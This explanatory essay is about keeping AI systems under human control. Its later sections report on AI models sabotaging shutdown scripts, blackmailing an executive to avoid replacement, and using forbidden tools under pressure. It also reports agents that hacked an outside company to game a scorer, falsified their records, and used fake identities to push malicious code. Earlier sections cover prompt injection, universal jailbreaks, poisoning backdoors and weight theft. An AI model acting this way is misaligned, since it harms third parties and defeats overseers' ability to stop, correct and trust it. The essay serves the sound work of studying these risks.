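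Institutions can also reduce human checking on the basis of evidence, as in Sweden's breast-screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, an AI system estimated the risk of cancer, and most scans it rated low-risk had one reader instead of two. This cut readings by 44 per cent, and radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers in the AI-supported group. The researchers measured the effect of removing a reader before hospitals widely adopted the change, whereas many Claude Code users turned off permission checks because the requests were a nuisance.

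Keeping a person in charge does not guarantee that they will exercise judgement. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct assessment about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to about 46 per cent. They were not under competitive pressure, so removing competition would not by itself fix this weakness.

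Airports partly address this problem with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. This helps keep screeners alert and shows supervisors what the screeners miss. A software company could similarly test its reviewers by planting faulty changes among the ones an agent submits. But reviewers who know they may be tested will take longer over each change, and the company will have to pay for that time even if its competitors do not.

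## Can adversaries take control away from the operator?

An adversary might take control from an AI system's operator by planting instructions in what the system reads, getting hold of its weights, or seizing the controls the operator uses to stop it. Each of these attacks needs its own defence, because training a model to reject hostile instructions does not protect its weights or its off-switch. Adversaries can also keep trying until one attempt succeeds, so a reviewer who misses one bad change in a thousand may be good enough for catching accidents but gives much less protection against deliberate attacks.

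### Why rare failures matter under attack

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.001, this gives the 63 per cent chance mentioned earlier for 1,000 tries, and an even chance for 693. If the developer makes the safeguard ten times as reliable, the chance that at least one of 1,000 tries succeeds falls below 10 per cent, but an attacker with cheap software can make 10,000 tries and bring it back to about 63 per cent.

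Developers can make repeated attacks harder by watching for them and closing the accounts responsible. Suppose each failed attempt has a 1 per cent chance of getting the account banned. An attacker then has about a 9 per cent chance of success before losing an account, and needs 11 accounts on average. Bans do not make any single attempt less likely to work, so their value depends on how hard it is to get a new account. Getting 11 accounts is easy if each needs only an email address, but may be hard if each requires a verified identity.

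Banning accounts is less effective against prompt injection, because the attacker may not have one. The hostile text arrives in an email or on a web page, and the AI system reads it while running on the victim's account. An attacker can also test many prompts on a private copy of the same product and use only the one that works, so the victim's logs contain only that attempt.

The formula also assumes that tries are independent, but real failures often have a common cause. Suppose half of all agents fail on 0.2 per cent of tries and the other half never fail. The average failure rate is still 0.1 per cent, but 1,000 tries against a randomly chosen agent have only a 43 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, because no number of tries will work against half of the agents. A common cause helps an attacker who has many targets, since one discovery may work on every company that uses the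 same model.

Shared weaknesses also reduce the benefit of adding safeguards. Two filters that each miss one attack in 100 would together miss one in 10,000 if their mistakes were independent. But if half the attacks that get past one filter also get past the other, the pair misses one in 200.

### Misuse and loss of control

In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually a user misusing a system that the developer still controls. If someone gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison, the developer's rules have failed and people may die, but the developer can still retrain the model, close the account or shut down the service.

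In a prompt injection, an outsider redirects an agent that is working for someone else. Hidden text in a supplier's invoice might make a payments company's agent send money to the wrong bank account. The company has then lost control of its agent for that task and may not know to intervene. A user can also take control from an operator, as when a patient persuades a clinic's assistant to reveal another patient's records.

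Hijacking can cost the operator money, whereas misuse usually harms people who have no dealings with the company that sold the chatbot. Competition should therefore improve protection against hijacking more than against misuse, at least where operators can tell which models are safer.

### Two public contests

Gray Swan, an AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested agents in a public contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents that ran on 22 leading models. The agents had rules to follow in each of 44 simulated settings, in fields such as finance, healthcare and customer support.

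The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of them, or roughly 3 per cent, made an agent break its rules. No model resisted every attempt. Attacks placed in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed directly into the chat. When the aim was a forbidden action rather than a forbidden statement, the rates were 36.8 and 4.2 per cent respectively. The comparison is inexact because the scenarios differed, but it suggests that agents were much worse at resisting instructions from a document than from a person.

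The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. One attack per behaviour produced 20 to 60 per cent of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attacks, the figure approached 100 per cent for most models. These results apply to an attacker who starts with a library of proven attacks, which is realistic once attacks circulate online.

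Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also tended to work on others, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. An operator who uses a second model to check the first may therefore get less protection than if the two models failed independently.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest on Gray Swan's platform that covered only attacks through outside material. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. An attack usually counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. This condition matters for human oversight because people often read only the final reply. A log of the agent's actions might reveal the attack, but few users would read hundreds of entries to find it.

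Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after 139 attempts at the lower rate and after eight at the higher. The lower rate is a real improvement in security, but it is not enough to protect an agent that reads thousands of emails from strangers.

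The number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Participants did not run out of working attacks, which supports the idea that persistent attackers are more likely to succeed. The totals do not show that attempts against a single target are independent, because they combine many people, scenarios and skill levels.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while a real attacker would first have to find this out. But a real attacker might be able to send several messages and adapt to the replies. The two contests also used different scenarios and rules, so the lower rates in 2026 do not prove that agents became safer.

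### How much effort does it take?

AISI tests leading models before and after release, often in cooperation with their developers. Its experts look for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* stated that the experts had found one in every system they tested.

The same report contains the best evidence of progress. AISI compared two models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological weapons. An expert needed ten minutes to break the earlier model using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later one required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about a fortyfold increase in effort. A novice would presumably need far longer, and might give up or attract attention.

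The fact that every system eventually failed is strong evidence against any guarantee that current safeguards will hold. But the growing effort needed to break them suggests that attackers can't always get what they want, because most people who might misuse a model lack the skill and patience of a professional tester. In its own policy, Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting its standard against jailbreaks but cannot guarantee this against attackers who continually adapt.

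Progress was uneven. AISI broke some recent systems with basic, widely available methods, and even well-protected models were often much easier to break on requests outside biology. A model's general ability explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in how well it resisted attack, and AISI concluded that resistance depended mainly on the developer's effort on defences. More capable models are therefore not automatically more secure, and a developer that cuts security spending to keep up with a rival can expect weaker protection.

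Attackers' methods improved too. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Decoder reported that AISI researchers developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours that spring, and that it worked on every malicious hacking request in the test. OpenAI changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked. The six hours cannot be compared directly with the seven hours for biology because the subject and the attackers' tools were different.

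According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI reported that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the attacks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Fixing known attacks makes new ones harder to find, but it doesn't show that none remain.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the newest comparison across companies, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimate what attacks cost. They tested leading models in June and July for FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, using 1,000 attacks assembled at random from known techniques and another 500 designed by an experienced tester. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, which covered hacking and several kinds of weapon.

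| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The most expensive model to attack costs more than 200 times as much as the cheapest. These costs assume the attacker uses the group's own software, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. Newer versions were not always safer. Grok 4.5 resisted all the biological attacks, including ten that had worked on Grok 4.3, but it did no better in the other four fields.

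Timm and colleagues got these zeros using only fixed attacks, not methods that adjust to a model's replies. They also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although AISI's experts had developed one in six hours. Security against common attacks is still useful because it stops people who can only copy what they find online, but it is weak evidence that a model would withstand a determined specialist.

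*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that someone refused by one model can try another. If several models are good enough for the attacker's purpose, the cheapest one to break determines the cost of the attack. A developer that raises the cost of breaking its model from $14,000 to $100,000 therefore does not stop an attacker who can break another suitable model for $58. The developer's spending helps only if its model can do something dangerous that the easier-to-break models cannot, or if the attacker is caught while trying different models.

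An operator is in a better position. The payments company can choose a resistant model and benefit even if every other company chooses badly. It can also limit the damage from a successful attack, for example by not letting the agent change bank details. That limit works even against unforeseen attacks because it does not depend on recognising hostile text.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves used Binance's own AI tool while stealing $6.3 billion from the company, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. It may be the largest financial theft ever. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times, gives the company's account.

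In June, the thieves first broke into the computer of an engineer on the team that builds Binance's wallets, the software that holds and moves its cryptocurrency. Binance discovered this and replaced the machine, but the thieves had learned who worked on the team. In September, they compromised another engineer's computer during what the engineer believed was an interview for a new job. On 20 October, they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. The theft began nine days later. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denied the accusation.

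Ori Segal, who runs a security company, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the use of the victim's AI. The rest, including the false recruiter and the reuse of stolen passwords, was familiar and needed no AI. Segal also gave conventional advice, saying that companies should never run unchecked outside code on a work computer and should promise not to punish employees who report a mistake made while looking for another job.

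This is good evidence that a company's AI tools can help an intruder who is already inside its network, but weaker evidence that AI made the theft possible, since thieves have moved between computers without such tools for decades. The AI also need not have malfunctioned, because it could have helped the thieves just by carrying out requests sent from an engineer's computer.

Binance's attempt to stop the theft shows a different weakness, an off-switch that covered only customers' withdrawals. The thieves emptied 233 million units of one currency from five wallets in four minutes. Binance received an alert and moved to suspend withdrawals, but this could not stop every transfer, because the thieves had obtained permissions that worked outside the normal process. Staff had to devise new procedures to cancel those permissions while the theft continued. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly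 four hours after the start, and Binance froze about $2.85 billion.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Once someone has copied a company's model, the company cannot change that copy. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them online. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already downloaded the weights and could share them.

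Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to ignore its safety rules and run it without the filters and monitoring on the developer's own service. They may also have damaged the model's corrigibility, and Nayebi proved that no general procedure can certify that an arbitrarily altered agent is still corrigible.

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, examined how to prevent such theft in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security by the strongest attacker that each should usually stop:

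| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Capable state in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Most capable state in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

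The levels show why a developer can be secure against most thieves and still be vulnerable to a few. Each higher level also costs more and is less convenient. Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them, which slows researchers who use the weights every day. They thought level 5 would require new research and help from governments.

Slowing down copying is one of the simpler defences against model theft. A thief can copy a model with a trillion one-byte weights over an office connection of one gigabit per second in a little over two hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabyte per second, the same copy takes more than 11 days, which gives the developer time to notice the theft. Anthropic adopted a limit of this type in 2025.

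Competition affects both how much security a developer needs and how much it can put in place. Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 security for the whole industry once AI can automate research, but wants the standard to depend on the most capable attacker likely to attempt theft. It adds that developers under a credible shared safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats. Without such a regime, rivals have more reason to steal a model as the race gets closer, because a stolen copy may save them years of work.

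Many developers publish their models' weights, and these open-weight models are only a short time behind the best closed ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open-weight models had about the same hacking ability as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, found a similar gap in general ability. It judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

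Safeguards on closed models therefore delay most people's access to dangerous abilities. If the delay lasts half a year, defenders can use that time to repair their software. But the delay helps only if defenders act, and a shorter gap between closed and open-weight models gives them less time to do so. AISI also warns against assuming that open-weight models will catch up just as quickly with the unusually large jump in hacking ability that some closed models made in April 2026.

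AISI's own tests show that a released model's safeguards do little. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few hacking tasks, but the testers got past its refusals just by asking again. One long simulated attack cost about $1.19 in computing with V4-Pro and about $85 with the closed models in the comparison, although V4-Pro didn't get as far as the best of them.

Some researchers hope to build safety into the weights by removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well in protein models and left their other abilities largely intact, but that further training could undo it. Someone who steals the weights and has the missing data can therefore train the model on it.

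Open release also gives some people more control. An operator that runs a model on its own machines can inspect it, keep its data private and go on using the model after the developer has lost interest or changed its prices. No outsider can alter the model or turn it off. These are advantages for a hospital or a small country, but both the advantages and the danger exist because the developer has given up its power over the copy.

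SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. Critics of early drafts feared that this would make open release impossible, because no developer can stop a model on someone else's computer. In the final text, the requirement covered only the training of a model and the copies and modified versions that the developer itself controlled. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, arguing that it focused on the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security.

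The narrower definition was sensible, since requiring developers to do the impossible would not be useful. But it left the copies that are hardest to control outside the shutdown requirement. For those copies, the bill relied instead on preventive measures, requiring developers to protect their models against theft and take reasonable care to avoid severe harm.

It would also have offered a partial remedy by requiring the owners of large computing clusters to be able to cut off certain customers. A thief who runs a stolen model on rented computers can lose access to them even if the developer never finds the copy. However, the requirement would have applied only when a customer used enough computing power to train one of the most expensive models. Running a finished model takes far less, so the requirement would not have covered most stolen copies in use.

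### Who holds the switch?

A perfectly corrigible agent at the payments company would obey a thief who had stolen the manager's password. An agent with some judgement might refuse the thief's order to empty the company's accounts, but it might also refuse a legitimate order to stop. Designers have to protect the channel through which commands arrive, because making the agent more or less obedient cannot remove this conflict.

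Operators often protect a system by requiring several people to agree. Suppose five managers hold keys to a system, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of their key to an attacker in a given year. If one key is enough to control the system, an attacker has a 23 per cent chance of gaining control that year. If three keys are needed, the chance is about 0.1 per cent.

The same rule makes an emergency stop slower. If each manager has an 80 per cent chance of being reachable in time, at least one of the five will almost certainly answer, but there is a 6 per cent chance that fewer than three will. A system can avoid much of this trade-off by letting any one manager stop it but requiring three to restart it or change its instructions. That arrangement suits a coding agent, which does little harm while idle, but not a system that runs a power grid, which an attacker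 may want to stop.

One attack may also compromise several keys. At Binance, the thieves used one engineer's computer to reach two more. Three keys on the same office network, or three managers who all trust the same AI assistant, offer much less protection than calculated.

Some attackers are insiders. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, every leading developer restrict what insiders, including its chief executive, can do with its models. A chief executive who can secretly change what an obedient system does controls everything the system controls, and an off switch doesn't limit that power if the chief executive also controls the switch.

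Someone can also build a hidden control into a model during training. In an October 2025 study by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, about 250 planted documents were enough to make a model respond to a secret trigger. That number hardly changed as the models grew from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on far more text. The study shows that someone other than the operator may have a way to control a model. But the trigger only made the models produce nonsense, so the study does not show that a few documents could make an agent spy for an attacker.

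In 2025, a proposal to put remote off switches in AI chips led to a public argument about whether adversaries could seize them. Members of Congress wanted to stop smugglers from bringing advanced AI chips into China, and some policy experts suggested adding a way to disable the chips remotely. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of such chips, to ask whether its products already had such a switch. On 5 August, David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, replied that its chips had no kill switches and should never have any.

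Reber argued that a switch in every chip would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states would try to exploit, and that owners could do nothing about it. He compared such a chip to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He also cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption device that gave the government a way to listen in. A researcher soon found a flaw in it.

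Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, since Chinese customers were unlikely to buy chips that the US government could turn off. But the danger is real, and it has precedents outside AI. In 2010, a former employee of a Texas car dealer used a colleague's account to disable more than 100 customers' cars through a system meant for people who missed their payments. In 2004 and 2005, unknown attackers tapped the phones of about 100 people in Greece, including the prime minister, by activating functions that the manufacturer had built into Vodafone's equipment for lawful police use.

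A remote kill switch can also be weak against the people it is meant to stop. A smuggler can keep stolen chips off the internet so that the command never arrives, while honest customers stay connected and exposed to the switch. Remote locks do sometimes work against thieves. In 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery from a dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine, moved it to Chechnya, and found that someone had locked it remotely. But a state that has spent millions on smuggled chips is more likely to anticipate a lock than tractor thieves are.

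One reply to Nvidia was that the main bill then before Congress, the Chip Security Act, did not contain the proposal Nvidia had attacked. The bill required a way to check where a chip was, not a way to turn it off. A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a signal from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It can appear farther away by answering late, but it cannot appear nearer. Someone who seized this system could learn where chips were, which is less dangerous than being able to stop them. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had developed location software that customers could choose to install.

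The reply only partly answers Reber. The bill also told officials to study further mechanisms, and a location check is of limited use if nobody can act on the result. Other researchers have therefore looked for safer ways to disable a chip. In 2024, James Petrie proposed chips that periodically need a new digital licence and stop or slow down when the old one expires. A smuggler who blocks all signals loses the use of the chip, and an attacker who breaks into the network cannot stop every chip at once, because each one keeps working until its licence expires.

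Whoever holds the key that signs the licences can withhold them from a rival, and a thief who copies the key can issue licences to anyone. Splitting the key among several organisations makes both harder, but it also makes delays to legitimate renewals more likely. The risk grows with the number of chips that depend on one key, and would be greatest under a treaty that put such controls in every AI chip.

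Nvidia's chips already depend on a secret of this kind, since they accept new low-level software only if it carries the company's digital signature. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers noted in a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that many of the functions needed to govern chips already existed in products on sale. That weakens the claim that any added control would create an entirely new type of danger. But another control could still be dangerous, because a key that could halt thousands of data centres would be worth far more to an attacker than one that can only update chips under their owners' supervision.

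## Do AI agents accept limits and shutdown, in tests and in use?

People can also lose control of an AI agent that no outsider has tampered with. Omohundro predicted in 2008 that almost any goal would give an AI system a reason to avoid being switched off, and since 2025 researchers have tested that prediction on commercial models.

### A shutdown warning in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models a set of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut the computer down. A model could allow the shutdown and leave the set unfinished, or interfere with the script and carry on. In its first account of the test, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs.

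Palisade had not told the models to accept shutdown in those runs, so it added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". OpenAI's o3 still sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, as did OpenAI's codex-mini in 12 and o4-mini in 1. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

Like Omohundro's chess robot, a model can behave this way without wanting to survive, if its training has rewarded it for completing tasks.

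Google DeepMind researchers reran the test and read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, reports that the model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete the maths problems, which it took to be its main goal. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting when the prompt stated that accepting shutdown took priority over the problems. Models that had no unfinished task always shut down when asked.

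This is good evidence against a general drive to survive, at least in those models, but it is less reassuring about control. An employee told to finish a stocktake and to leave if the fire alarm rings knows which instruction takes priority. If an agent has to be told, its operator has to foresee every task that might conflict with a stop command.

Palisade then tried stricter wording on more models. In one prompt, it told models that they must allow shutdown even if their task was incomplete, and that this took priority over every other instruction. Stricter prompts mostly reduced resistance, but Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reported that resistance by xAI's Grok 4 rose from 93 to 97 per cent of runs. Models also resisted more often when Palisade told them that they would never run again. Ambiguity in the instructions does not obviously explain that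 increase.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade, reports the full results, which cover thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Models differed greatly in how often they resisted shutdown, and the wording of the instruction to allow it also mattered. Models were consistently less likely to obey when this instruction was in the system prompt, which the operator writes, than when it was in the user's message. This surprised Schlatter and colleagues, and it is inconvenient because operators would normally put a rule about shutdown in the system prompt.

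Thorstad argues that, if the most resistant model is left out, most of the same findings on the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance. He also doubts that the experiments reveal much about how models behave when both the shutdown request and the reasons for it are clear. A maths quiz gives a model no reason to think that carrying on would hurt anyone, so it is weak evidence of whether the same model would resist shutdown when its actions were leading to a catastrophe.

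Palisade has since run the test on a patrolling robot dog controlled by Grok 4, with a physical button labelled as the dog's off-switch in view of its camera. When the camera showed a person pressing the button, the model interfered with the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. The model could interfere only because Palisade had wired the button through software the model could edit. Connecting the button directly to the battery would solve the problem for a robot dog, but not for a program running on many rented servers.

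### When the model faces replacement

Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025 by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, tested 16 models from several developers by having them handle email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model with another system and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive over the affair in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 per cent.

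Replacing a model is a way of correcting it, so the study tests corrigibility. Lynch and colleagues also separated two possible causes of the blackmail, a threat to the model and a conflict between its assigned goal and the company's new plans, and either could be enough. The LessWrong essay *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* notes that blackmail under the threat of replacement alone hinted at an instinct for self-preservation, but argues that unclear instructions are the more likely cause. Explicit instructions against such behavior reduced the blackmail but did not end it.

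The researchers contrived the scenario by placing the means of blackmail among a handful of emails and closing off most of the milder options. Anthropic knew of no case of such conduct in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 6.5 per cent of the runs in which it stated that it was in a test, and in 55.1 per cent of those in which it stated that the situation was real. This does not prove that belief caused the difference, because the runs were grouped by the model's own statements rather than assigned at random, but it counts against the idea that models misbehave only when they think nothing is at stake.

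Later Claude models rarely did this in the same scenarios, but they also recognised more often that they were being tested. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to that recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, some of the misconduct returned.

Newer studies differ on how much a model's resistance to shutdown depends on the prompt. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared once prompts stopped stressing how much the goal mattered, and that businesses almost never write such prompts. The same article describes experiments at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which models protected other models. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had a record of friendly dealings with. Dawn Song, one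 of the researchers, told Fortune that the prompts did not stress the task or goal. A drive to finish its own work does not easily explain why a model would keep another one running. The model may instead be applying what it learned from human writing about loyalty to colleagues, which would call for a different remedy.

### Models tuned to win

None of these experiments involved competition. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), by Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University, did, and takes its name from a popular essay that uses the god Moloch as an image of rivalry that leaves everyone worse off. El and Zou had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. A simulated audience, played by another language model, chose between competing texts, and the researchers trained the writers on the texts that won. They highlight these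 changes relative to the untrained models:

| Contest | Gain for the trained model | What else increased |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | Disinformation, by 22.3%; populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%; encouragement of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

The models became less truthful even though they were instructed to stick to the facts. The percentages are relative, so the largest could describe a rise from two false posts in a hundred to about six. Real customers might also punish lies that a simulated audience never discovers.

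The experiment tests honesty, not control. Nobody tried to stop or correct the models, and El and Zou could have ended the training at any time. But it does show one way competition can change a model's behaviour without anyone asking for the change. An operator who rewards sales also gets some deception, and will find it only by looking for it. The result would bear on human oversight if developers tuned agents in the same way to please the people who review their work.

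*PropensityBench* (2025), by Udari Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues, varied the pressure on agents. Each of its 5,874 scenarios gives an agent a task, a permitted tool and a more harmful tool that it must not use. The permitted tool keeps failing while messages raise the pressure step by step. These may announce a nearer deadline, a financial loss or a shortage of resources, threaten to replace the agent, offer it more power, or suggest that nobody is watching.

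Across twelve models, agents used a forbidden tool in about 19 per cent of scenarios without pressure and about 47 per cent under pressure, ranging from 10.5 per cent for o3 to 79 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents also broke the rule more often when the tool had a harmless-sounding name, which suggests that some had learned to avoid alarming words more than harmful acts.

This test measures whether agents follow rules. It is closer to a test of control than El and Zou's because permissions are one way people direct an agent, and because the same models faced the same tasks with and without pressure. However, the tools were simulated, and no scenario measured whether an agent would stop on command. A tight deadline in a prompt also doesn't have to come from competition, though a company hurrying to keep up with a rival is more likely to set one.

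### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer.

METR sent two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, to OpenAI's offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings from about 1,300 transcripts. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they could all install software from the same internal store, which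 was not designed to keep users apart. Agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other there. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI had an earlier warning. By its account, agents had used such message boards in training since May, and on 26 June one gained administrator access to the software store. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the store caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some tests, fixed the flaw that had given agents administrator access and moved to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages. It approved a restart on 7 July, and within a day agents were leaving messages again, because doing so required only permission to install software.

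Several limits therefore failed together. The barrier between agents was weaker than OpenAI had assumed, and agents reached the open internet through the store and through a hacked computer belonging to another company's customer. OpenAI had turned off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers, filters that block help with hacking, as testers commonly do to measure a model's full ability. Wijk and colleagues think these filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The written instructions allowed agents to use only the specified flaw, and agents acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack joined it anyway.

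Hundreds of agents hacked an outside company, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had already discovered how to produce the correct answers, but they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would inspect their transcripts for cheating. They wanted to get round that check. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so an agent could have submitted its improper answer and received full marks.

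Some of the agents' conduct is evidence against self-preservation as a motive. Agents volunteered for experiments that risked failing their own tasks, and several crashed or ended their own runs to get information for the others. One would expect this of agents that pursue success at a task, including other agents' success, and give little weight to continuing to run. Such agents could still undermine control. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents falsified the record of some of their actions. The cases investigators found were small trials aimed at the scorer, but a person reading the transcript would have seen the same false record.

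Nobody ended the attack with a stop command. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but think an outside process probably killed the agents. On 13 July, the victim, Hugging Face, locked out the rest. Two of the remaining agents accepted the lockout. One considered obtaining a new access token but decided to wait, and the other told the message board that its access was dead. The trouble continued at OpenAI, where agents had administrator rights over some of the company's own computers by 19 July. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the research model.

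OpenAI chose the dates the investigators examined and could redact its non-public information. The investigation did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The investigation also leaves open whether competition rushed the restart, which came three days after the outage. Nothing in the published account connects the decision to restart to a rival.

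### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

Two weeks later, AI agents acted against real people or organisations during AISI's own tests. AISI had given seven models a challenge that involved finding protected data on a simulated network, and this happened in 10 of the 122 runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible in one of its 35 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

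In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

The agent did not have to escape from anything, because AISI had deliberately given it internet access to download tools. AISI had also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. Nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone, because AISI thought a model with safety training would not need that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope. But Mythos 5 behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed.

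The behaviour began on 25 July, but nobody knew about it until 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

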